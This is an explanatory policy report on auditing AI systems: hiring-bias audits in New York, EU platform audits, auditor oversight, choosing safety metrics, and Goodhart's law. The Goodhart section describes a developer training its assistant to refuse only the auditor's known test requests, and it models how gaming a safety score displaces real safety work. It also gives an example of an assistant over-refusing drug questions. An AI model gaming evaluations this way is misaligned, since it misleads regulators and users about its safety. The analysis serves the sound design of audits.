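In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law and called enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), though some companies may account for more than one case. All 32 companies had posted something, so neither check could detect employers that had posted nothing.

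The department relied mainly on complaints to find non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's general helpline, about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these bias audits, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer instead. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because the department depends on complaints for its evidence and the helpline sent most of the test calls elsewhere.

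The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits and more help from the city's technology office. Citing limited resources, it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, and it would not commit to fully investigating the potential breaches the Comptroller had found.

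The department has since gained resources. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In September 2026, the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay, so it can take on a large company when it prioritizes a case. It is less clear whether it will do the same for hiring tools.

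### Annual audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year and respond to it. The law also gives a regulator the power to fine them. Auditors check how a company moderates content, recommends posts, handles advertising and manages risks to society, and whether it follows any voluntary codes it has signed.

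The platform commissions and pays for the audit, although the Act has rules on conflicts of interest and limits long relationships with one auditor (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). The auditor's opinion on a duty can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to draw up a reply in which it explains what it will do or justifies refusing.

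The first reports, published at the end of 2024, covered 19 services. Auditors gave every service except Wikipedia at least one negative opinion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which draws on an analysis by KPMG, one of the auditors. In the second round, 19 of the 21 services that had reported by early December 2025 received at least one negative opinion. However, the share of negative opinions across all duties fell from 11% to 6%, and the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%.

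Some of this improvement may be real, since most of the companies had a year to fix problems. But the shares of positive, partly positive and negative opinions add up to 100% in both years, so they seem to leave out duties on which auditors gave no opinion. If an auditor withholds an opinion that would have been negative, the figures look better.

FTI Consulting, the first auditor of X (formerly Twitter), was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on how a platform assessed and reduced risks to society. It found basic gaps in X's assessment of its recommendations, moderation and advertising. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but did not give it to FTI.

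X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the European Commission was investigating them and might disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no opinion on any duty the Commission was investigating (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). AliExpress was the only other one of the original 19 services to change its auditor.

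BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, the firms behind 17 of the first 19 audits. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had received no opinion on some of the same duties. The industry group argues that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Missing evidence is a good reason to qualify an opinion, but it does not justify withholding one when the auditor has enough evidence to find a failure. FTI did give an opinion during an investigation, which gave outsiders useful information.

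Many of the opinions auditors did give rested on paperwork. For example, a platform must assess a new feature's risks before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies for deciding when this rule applies, but did not say that any particular launch should have been assessed. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also criticises auditors' reluctance to interpret the law or properly assess risks from recommender systems. The audits were more useful on narrower duties. Zornetta reports that they revealed significant discrepancies in how platforms carried out their transparency duties, a problem that had been difficult to check from the platforms' own reports.

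### Whether the Commission used the audits

In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million for poor advertising transparency and a misleading system of verification badges. The Commission had opened the investigation in December 2023, about a year before the first audit reports came out, so the audits did not prompt it. The Commission bases its decisions on its own legal findings, according to Albert, although an audit can add to the evidence it considers. When it issued the fine, the Commission was still investigating whether X had met the risk management duties on which FTI had criticised it.

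TikTok avoided a fine over advertising by making binding commitments, including a public archive of adverts. Audits may have helped investigators decide what to ask, but the outcome is not good evidence that an adverse audit leads to enforcement. The European Commission could make audits more useful by telling auditors when they may withhold an opinion and by explaining in its decisions how it used their findings.

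### Who checks the auditors

New York City does not approve bias auditors, and the White House accord does not define who is qualified to assess an AI company. Desai points out that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work. The gap she describes is real, though stricter rules could bring business to the firm she runs, Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments.

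To accredit an auditor, an outside body checks its competence, methods and independence. This can keep out people who lack the skills, but a skilled auditor may still do a careless job. Repeating a sample of the tests, as the Gujarat researchers did, or inspecting the auditor's files can reveal careless work.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the files of firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron collapsed. The board inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. Inspectors select some of the firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. They record a serious deficiency if the firm gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it.

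The PCAOB found deficiencies of this kind in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% of those it inspected in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. A company's accounts can be correct even if its audit was deficient. For example, an auditor might fail to check the value of a client's property properly, and the value might still be right. The rates also don't represent audits in general, because inspectors often choose riskier audits and concentrate on their hardest parts. The rates may have fallen because auditors did better work or because inspectors selected different audits.

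Still, financial auditors have had decades of shared standards and more than 20 years of inspections. If inspectors continue to find this many unsupported opinions, the first AI auditors are unlikely to do much better. An inspector of AI auditors would also have few audits to review. If five firms did two audits a year each, one bad audit would change the deficiency rate by ten percentage points, so readers would learn more from detailed criticism than from the rate.

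Inspectors also have to keep secret which audits they will inspect. KPMG agreed to pay $50 million in 2019, partly because some of its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and had revised files in advance. An AI auditor could do the same if it knew which of its tests a second team would repeat.

The PCAOB can fine firms, bar individuals and cancel a firm's registration. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can also stop an accountant from auditing listed companies. In 2024 it permanently suspended the firm BF Borgers, whose failures to follow auditing standards affected more than 1,500 filings, and the firm agreed to pay $12 million. A regulator might hesitate to permanently suspend one of the few teams that can test a frontier AI model, so it would also need smaller penalties, such as fines or a period in which another team reviews all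 of the auditor's work.

### Liability and safe harbours

A published audit can become evidence in court. Suppose that publishing a poor bias audit would add $200,000 to an employer's expected legal costs. If there is a 5% chance that the city will notice the missing audit and impose a $500,000 penalty, hiding the audit would cost an average of $25,000, so an employer that cares only about money would hide it.

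The risk of a lawsuit over biased results changed in 2025. In April, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that disadvantage a group without proven intent. In December, New York State wrote such claims into its human rights law. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns that employers take a risk if they keep using a tool after data show it has a discriminatory effect, even though New York City does not require them to act on an audit.

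Software companies may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates. According to National Law Review's *AI Employment Law*, a federal court let claims against Workday proceed in 2024 on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 conditionally allowed a collective action over age discrimination. Those rulings did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. If courts accept the theory, software makers will have a stronger reason to fix a biased tool for all their customers, which a single employer usually cannot do.

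A safe harbour protects a company from certain legal consequences if it meets set conditions. It could encourage employers to publish bad results, but a broad one would leave injured people without a remedy, much like the legal shield California dropped from SB 813. A narrower version might stop claimants from using an audit as evidence for six months if the company published it immediately, fixed the problem and passed an independent retest. Claimants could still sue using other evidence.

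Auditors' own liability needs a similar compromise. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that careless accountants generally did not owe damages to outsiders who had relied on their work. The judges feared that liability to everyone who read an audit would have no limit. Under the same rule, a member of the public who relied on a careless AI audit might get nothing. The withheld opinions in Europe suggest the opposite danger, that an auditor too worried about being sued may refuse to say anything useful. A law could protect auditors who did careful work and explained their evidence, and still allow claims for fraud or gross carelessness.

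### Compulsory audits and minimum compliance

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her and reports that she points to the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. New York's experience supports her, because the law there requires audits that measure bias but does not require anyone to reduce it.

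Her colleague Matt O'Shaughnessy warns that companies do the minimum when an assessment is only a legal requirement. His warning also fits New York, where an employer can comply by posting a few tables in an obscure part of its website. According to Jefferson Public Radio, guidelines he helped write recommend that auditors examine incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology. For example, managers might lose a bonus if they delay a release to fix a safety problem, and a company that wants only a certificate is unlikely to tell the auditor.

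This is a good argument against weak legal duties, but voluntary audits have a worse problem, because a company that expects a bad result can decline to be audited. Without Local Law 144, researchers would probably have had far fewer than 116 bias audits to study. A legal duty can also apply to companies that would never volunteer for an audit.

Much of an audit's effect depends on what the law requires companies to do afterward. Local Law 144 requires employers to measure bias in their hiring tools and publish the results. The Digital Services Act also requires companies to respond to the auditor's recommendations, but X was able to reject its auditor's advice and hire another firm. In Gujarat, where more honest audits did reduce pollution, the regulator could shut off a factory's water or electricity and often did. An AI law should therefore require companies to fix serious faults by a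 deadline and pay for a retest. Otherwise, a company can pay for a good audit, publish it and leave the faults unfixed.

Congress may soon have to decide whether to make repairs compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside frontier AI developers, and Broadband Breakfast lists compulsory repairs among the open questions for the new Democratic House. Companies would fight adverse findings harder if repairs were compulsory, and auditors sometimes make mistakes, so developers would need a right of appeal. An appeal could take months, so in the case of the assistant, the regulator could order the developer to switch on the filter for its business customers until the appeal is over.

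## How measurable proxies for safety and fairness are chosen

Before a regulator can order a repair, someone has to decide which test results count as a fault. This takes six steps: naming the target property, defining it, picking an indicator, sampling cases, setting a threshold and linking the result to a decision. A poor choice at any step can make the result misleading, even if the auditor runs the test perfectly.

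### From a property to a decision

For the hypothetical assistant, the target property is that it doesn't help people commit serious crimes. The auditor has to define this more precisely, for example by deciding whether a refusal that names a useful textbook counts as help. The indicator is the share of dangerous requests that the assistant answers. To measure it, the auditor needs a sample of requests and a way to score the replies, perhaps using another AI model. The threshold in the developer's claim is 1 in 1,000, and the regulator decides what happens if the assistant exceeds it.

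Early choices limit later ones. If the definition puts lock-picking tips and nerve agent instructions in one category, the regulator can't set a separate threshold for each. If it separates them, the auditor needs a large sample of each.

Regulators make the same choices for very different purposes:

| Step | Bias in a hiring tool | Deciding which AI models need scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Target property | The tool treats applicants fairly | The model could cause a catastrophe |
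| Definition | It favours people of each race and sex at similar rates | It is about as capable as the most advanced models |
| Indicator | Impact ratio | Computing operations used in training |
| Sample | Past applicants | None; the figure covers the whole training run |
| Threshold | 0.8 | 10²⁶ operations in Illinois, 10²⁵ in the EU |
| Decision | Whether to look into possible discrimination | Whether extra duties apply |

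### Whether the test measures the property

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the property people care about. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which they could not measure directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied it to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI models. Their 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences.

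Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that its creators offered as a way to probe a model's reasoning. They consider it a generally valid test of school maths. It is weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general, because the problems also require a model to read well and do arithmetic. Models also did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that they had seen some of the originals in training.

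Of the 445 papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Safety benchmarks often rely on disputed terms such as "harmlessness". Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Many took at least some of their questions from whatever source was convenient, which can bias a test in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on that exam doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers.

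The review left out tests that companies publish without peer review, so its percentages may not apply to the safety tests that developers run on their own models.

### Whether the result holds in real use

Ecological validity is the degree to which a result holds in the conditions where people use the system. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks.

The way a tester connects to a model can affect its test scores. Researchers usually send test questions through an application programming interface (API), a connection for software, while most of the public uses a chat website or app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The ranking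 of the seven systems also changed, with an average correlation of 0.52 between the two sets of rankings (1 would mean the same order).

Some of the differences between the API and chat versions were much larger. One test of flattery gives a model two opposite versions of the same personal dispute and checks whether it sides with the user both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than in the chat version, so an auditor who tested only the API would have badly underestimated how much the chat version flatters people. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but worse on the chat website.

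Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat results through the API by adding the companies' presumed hidden instructions to their requests and by changing the available settings. Neither method reliably closed the gap between the API and chat results. They could not confirm that each company used exactly the same model for both, so different models may explain some of the gap. The cause hardly matters to an auditor, because the API score does not reflect how the chat product performs in either case.

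According to *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026), the best test cases come from the people who will use the system. These are hard to collect before release, so the framework starts from examples that stand in for real requests. It evaluates new test cases separately on content and style. For example, a question about poisons might cover what real users ask about but read like an exam paper. After release, an auditor with access to the logs can replace the invented requests with real ones.

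### How many tests the 1 in 1,000 claim needs

Suppose the auditor sends the assistant 1,000 dangerous requests and it answers none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 tests the bound is about 3 in 1,000, three times what the developer claims. To support the claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 tests, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. The auditor has to choose the plan in advance, because adding tests after each failure until the result looks good raises the chance of a false pass above 5%.

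This is a demanding standard for an honest developer. If the assistant's true failure rate is 0.8 in 1,000, the claim is true, but the assistant has only a 9% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. An auditor would need about 150,000 tests to have an 80% chance of confirming the claim. To pass a smaller test, a developer therefore needs a system much safer than it claims.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and the scoring is accurate. If the auditor writes 300 requests and rewords each one ten times, and the assistant treats all ten versions alike, the auditor has only 300 independent tests and a bound of 1 in 100. If the model that scores the replies misses a fifth of the dangerous ones, the auditor needs about 3,700 tests instead of 3,000.

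The bound applies only to the kind of requests the auditor sampled. About 5% of requests come from the business customers' unfiltered products, where the assistant answers 30 in 1,000. A representative sample of 3,000 would include about 150 of these requests, and the auditor could expect four or five failures among those. If all 3,000 requests went through the developer's own app, where the rate is 1 in 2,000, the auditor would have a 22% chance of seeing no failures.

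A low rate of dangerous answers per request doesn't fully capture safety, because a person can try many times. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who made 700 independent attempts would have about an even chance of getting a dangerous answer. If the regulator is mainly worried about determined criminals, it should also ask how long a skilled tester takes to get one.

### Impact ratios for hiring tools

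An impact ratio divides the rate at which a tool selects people from one group by its rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 benchmark in the "four-fifths rule" of the US government's 1978 guidelines on employee selection. Under the guidelines, agencies will generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), which quotes the guidelines, objects to researchers treating the rule as the legal test for discrimination.

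If a second tool selects 70% of women and 80% of men, the ratio of selection rates is 0.875, which is above the benchmark, though the gap is still 10 percentage points. The second tool looks worse than the first if the auditor compares rejection rates instead. It rejects 30% of women and 20% of men, so women are 50% more likely to be rejected, compared with about 17% more likely under the first tool.

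The cut-off between selection and rejection can matter as much as the formula. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), researchers had a language model rate job candidates on a scale that went up to 5. White candidates did better than others when the pass mark was 4, and worse when it was 5. With a pass mark of 3, the groups did about equally well, but about 95% of all candidates passed.

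Auditors also have to decide which applicants to count together. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers, which the company pymetrics had screened using online games. Overall, pymetrics' software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of about 0.90. When the researchers analyzed each job separately, 10.6% of the jobs with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and those jobs received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications.

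Bommasani and colleagues give an extreme example in which a tool recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet the overall selection rates for men and women could still be equal. They want auditors to test each job separately, and they note that New York City's example calculation appears to merge data from different employers. Testing each job is fairer to applicants but leaves the auditor with smaller samples. If a tool selects five of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8, and rejecting one more woman would lower it to 0.6.

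None of these ratios measures whether a tool selects good workers. A lottery would tend towards a perfect ratio of 1 but would be useless for choosing staff. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell whether the pymetrics software picked good workers.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) defines the equal opportunity difference as the gap between groups in the share of suitable applicants that a hiring tool selects. Employers rarely have the information needed to calculate it, because they don't find out how well the people they rejected would have done.

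The two metrics can also conflict. Suppose half the applicants in group A would do a job well but only a quarter of those in group B would, perhaps because group B had worse schools. A tool that selected exactly those people would have an equal opportunity difference of zero and an impact ratio of 0.5. To raise the ratio to 0.8 without rejecting any suitable applicants from group A, the employer would have to select 40% of group B, including many people who would struggle in the job. Choosing between these metrics means deciding what fairness requires, and an auditor has no special authority to decide that.

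The federal government is moving away from the four-fifths rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the law against employment discrimination. In October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent the White House a rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The commission planned to complete the rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027. The Justice Department's opinion is not a court ruling, and employers could still face claims under the law itself. Auditors in New York City would still have to calculate impact ratios, but they would have less official guidance on what a ratio of 0.75 means.

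### Computing power as a trigger for scrutiny

Illinois and the EU use training compute, the number of operations a computer performs to train a model, to help decide which AI developers face extra duties. Compute is a proxy for what legislators care about, which is what a model can do, and a company can estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of word fragments in the training data, then by six. By that rule, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion fragments takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the Illinois threshold.

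Compute is also relatively hard to hide, because a large training run needs many specialised chips from a small number of manufacturers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) states that the main reason to use compute in law is that it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance, though it accepts that compute identifies them imperfectly.

Better algorithms weaken the connection between compute and capability. Estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) suggest that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, in two years it would take about 10²⁵ at the slower rate and less than 3 × 10²² at the faster one. At either rate, a model with that ability could fall well below the Illinois threshold.

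Developers can also build on existing models by training a small model on the answers of a larger one, or by retraining a finished model for a new purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that such retraining typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

A model can also become more capable by using more computation when it answers, for example by working through a problem at length or trying many solutions and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on this kind of computation. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord warns that this extra computation could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. He adds that there are limits, since an older model might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much computation.

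Ord suggests keeping the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from extra inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a single measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This combined measure is more complete but harder to enforce, because inference compute depends on how much customers later spend. Ord's proposal keeps most of the simplicity that made compute attractive, though regulators would need to agree on which kinds of training count.

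Training compute is acceptable as a rough proxy here because crossing the threshold only brings more scrutiny. The threshold should arguably be low, since a dangerous model below it may escape independent examination altogether, which is worse than auditing a harmless model unnecessarily. However, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that setting a threshold below the level of the most advanced models could create unnecessary burdens. Compute is unsuitable for deciding whether a model is safe, since two models with the same training compute can have very different safeguards.

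### Why the easy measure displaces the important one

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "proxy displacement" for treating a convenient metric as a valid measure of something complex without evidence that it is one. This can happen without dishonesty. An automated test produces a number overnight that the developer can compare with last month's. Investigators could spend months trying to find out whether an AI assistant has helped anyone commit a crime, and they might never know. After a few years, the automated test also has a history of results, which makes it harder to replace.

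Short-term tests also tend to displace long-term ones. An AI tutor may raise pupils' marks while they are using it, but a school that measures only those marks won't find out whether the pupils can do the work on their own a year later.

Each choice of metric also benefits someone. Testing only in English benefits a developer whose assistant is weaker in other languages. A hiring software company may look better if the auditor pools results from all its clients. Auditors can sell the same automated test to many customers, and regulators like a clear number because it is easier to defend in court than a qualitative judgement. The people who lose from these choices, such as rejected applicants and speakers of less common languages, rarely help make them. An audit report should therefore state who proposed each metric and which alternatives the auditor rejected.

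### Several metrics, expert judgement and safety cases

Using several metrics makes a single poorly chosen one less likely to decide the result. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes how benchmarks that supposedly measure the same ability can rank models differently, so a customer who checks only one may pick the wrong model. For the assistant, an auditor could report the overall failure rate, the failure rate on the most dangerous requests, the time a skilled tester needs to get a dangerous answer, and the number of confirmed incidents.

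Systems are hard to compare when metrics rank them differently. One assistant may have a lower failure rate while another resists skilled testers for longer. Combining the results into a single score makes comparison easy but can hide a serious weakness behind good results elsewhere. Setting a separate pass mark for each metric avoids this but produces more false alarms. If each of four independent tests wrongly fails a safe system 5% of the time, that system has a 19% chance of failing at least one.

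Experts can notice problems that no metric covers, and people who know the work can help design better tests. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, involved journalists in designing evaluations for their own profession. But experts often disagree. In the study by Bean and colleagues, pairs of reviewers assessed the same 46 papers with the same detailed questions, and their average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two auditors judging a company's safety culture with less precise questions could easily reach different conclusions.

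A safety case combines metrics and judgement in a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

The developer of the assistant might argue that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, that the test requests resemble real ones, that every customer's product runs with the filter, and that nobody can change the filter without a new test. The auditor would then look for the weakest of these claims. Here that is the third, because the business customers' products run without the filter. The failure rate alone would not have led anyone to check this.

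Safety cases are slow to write and hard to compare, since two developers may structure the argument differently and rely on different evidence. Preparing one can also become a formality. A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. An official review in 2009 found that the case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe.

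Regulators could make safety cases easier to compare by requiring every developer to include a few common measures. For instance, each developer might have to report its assistant's failure rate on the same 3,000 requests, drawn from real use by an independent body, and add evidence about risks specific to its own product. Regulators could use the common results to see which assistant refuses more often, but they would still have to read the rest of each case to decide whether the assistant is safe enough.

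## Why a measure weakens when it becomes a target

Suppose a regulator lets companies sell only the assistants with the lowest failure rates on a common set of 3,000 requests. Developers will work to lower that rate, and it may fall much further than the rate at which real users get dangerous answers. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can cause this, alone or in combination: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

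### Four mechanisms

Regressional failure happens because the highest scores tend to reflect luck as well as quality. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of its assistant, each of which answers 2 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and tests each version on 1,000 requests. Each version has about a 14% chance of answering none of them, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one gets a perfect result. If the developer submits that version and its result to an auditor, nobody has cheated, but the version is no safer than the other 19. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

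Extremal failure happens when a relationship holds over the usual range but breaks down beyond it. An auditor may find that, among ordinary assistants, those that refuse more requests are safer. But an assistant that refuses every question about drugs will also refuse to tell a parent what to do when a child has swallowed some. The breakdown can occur because the original data were too limited to show the true relationship, or because conditions change, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because it involves a sharp change in behaviour.

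Causal failure happens when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Careful companies may write long safety reports, so an auditor could reasonably treat a long report as a good sign. If the regulator then requires reports of at least 200 pages, careless companies will write longer reports without becoming more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which informative answers tend to be longer but making an answer longer does not improve it.

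In adversarial failure, someone with different goals exploits the measure. For example, a developer might find out which requests the auditor uses and train its assistant to refuse exactly those. Manheim and Garrabrant call this exploitation a "cobra effect" when the overseer's own reward prompts it. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

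People can also exploit a measure that is used to judge others. Suppose a regulator licenses the auditors who score highest in an exam on automated testing. A developer that prefers auditors who never interview staff could pay to coach those auditors for the exam. The regulator would then license the developer's preferred auditors while still following its rule.

### Choosing the best of many

A simple model shows how much luck contributes to a winning score. Each candidate's score M is the sum of its true value V and an error E:

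M = V + E

V and E are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since they vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score, so a candidate with score M has an expected true value of M/2.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among 100 candidates is about 3.55 on average. The candidate with that score has a true value of about 1.77 on average. An overseer who could see true values would find a candidate worth 2.51 on average, and one who chose at random would average 0.

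The score is also less informative among the highest-scoring candidates. The correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all candidates but only 0.38 among the top tenth by score, because their scores differ less and luck explains more of their order. A test that easily separates good assistants from bad ones may therefore rank the best few poorly.

An overseer who knows how large the errors are can correct for this by halving every score. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* describes regressional failure as apparently the easiest kind to beat. Halving the scores doesn't change which candidate comes first, so the top scorer is still the best choice, though not as good as it looked. The overseer can also retest the winner on fresh requests, where it would score 1.77 on average because its earlier luck would not carry over.

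### When errors are rare but large

Halving works because very large errors almost never occur under a bell curve. Suppose instead that a scoring bug adds 10 points to 1 in 100 candidates. In a group of 100, the bug has a 63% chance of affecting at least one candidate, and an affected candidate nearly always wins. The winner's average true value falls from 1.77 to about 0.8.

Candidates that score 4 have an average true value of 2, while those that score 10 have an average of 0. Beyond a certain point, then, a higher score means a lower average true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds the same pattern when errors follow a power law, under which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If extreme errors are also more common than extreme true values, score and true value are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

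Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse how the true value of the chosen candidates changes as the overseer demands ever higher scores. If scoring errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the chosen candidates end up no better than average. If errors are independent and have a light enough tail, and true value has no upper limit, the candidates' true value keeps rising. The chatbot scoring models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, but they acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice.

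Auditors may find it hard to tell which case they face, because a small sample often contains no extreme errors. An auditor who checks 50 scores by hand has about a 61% chance of missing the bug.

### Rewarding the score

So far, the candidates have not reacted to the test. If a developer's income depends on its score, it has a reason to raise the score by whatever means is cheapest. Suppose it can do so through real safety work, a, or through gaming, g, such as training on leaked test questions. It earns b for each point and bears the cost of both, so its profit is:

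b(a + g) − a²/2 − g²/(2k)

The number k says how easy it is to game the test. An extra unit of real work earns b and costs a, so the developer keeps adding real work until a = b. An extra unit of gaming earns b and costs g/k, so it stops gaming at g = kb. With b = 1, the results are:

| Ease of gaming (k) | Real work | Gaming | Score | Share of costs spent on gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
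| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

As k rises from 1 to 9, the score rises from 2 to 10 and real work stays at 1. A regulator who sees only the scores might conclude that the industry has become five times safer. In this version of the model, gaming wastes money but does not make the assistant more dangerous.

### When gaming takes time from real work

It does make the assistant more dangerous if the same engineers have to do both. To represent this, add ag/10 to the developer's costs, so that each kind of work makes the other more expensive. The amount of real work the developer chooses is then:

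a = b(1 − k/10)/(1 − k/100)

With b = 1 and k = 1, the developer does 0.91 units of real work and scores 1.8. With k = 9, it does only 0.11 units and scores 9.0. The score is five times as high, even though real work has fallen by almost nine-tenths. Once k reaches 10, the developer does no real work, and a larger reward only increases gaming.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed the general theory of how rewards shift effort between tasks. They begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if two tasks compete for an agent's effort and the principal can measure only one, the principal should reward the measured one less. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage,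 even if the measure is accurate.

Suppose a developer's safety engineers are happy to work 40 hours a week for a salary. Their manager asks them to spend 20 hours on testing and 20 on investigating incidents, but she can measure only the testing. If she adds a small bonus for each test the AI assistant passes, an engineer who cares only about pay and finds both tasks equally tiring will spend all 40 hours on testing. If the testing is worthless when nobody investigates incidents, the manager would have been better off paying only the salary. Real engineers usually care about more than the bonus, so they would probably shift less of their time.

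The fixed-wage result also assumes that people will do some useful work without a bonus. That seems reasonable for engineers who chose to work on safety, but less so for a company that has to choose between safety work and an earlier release.

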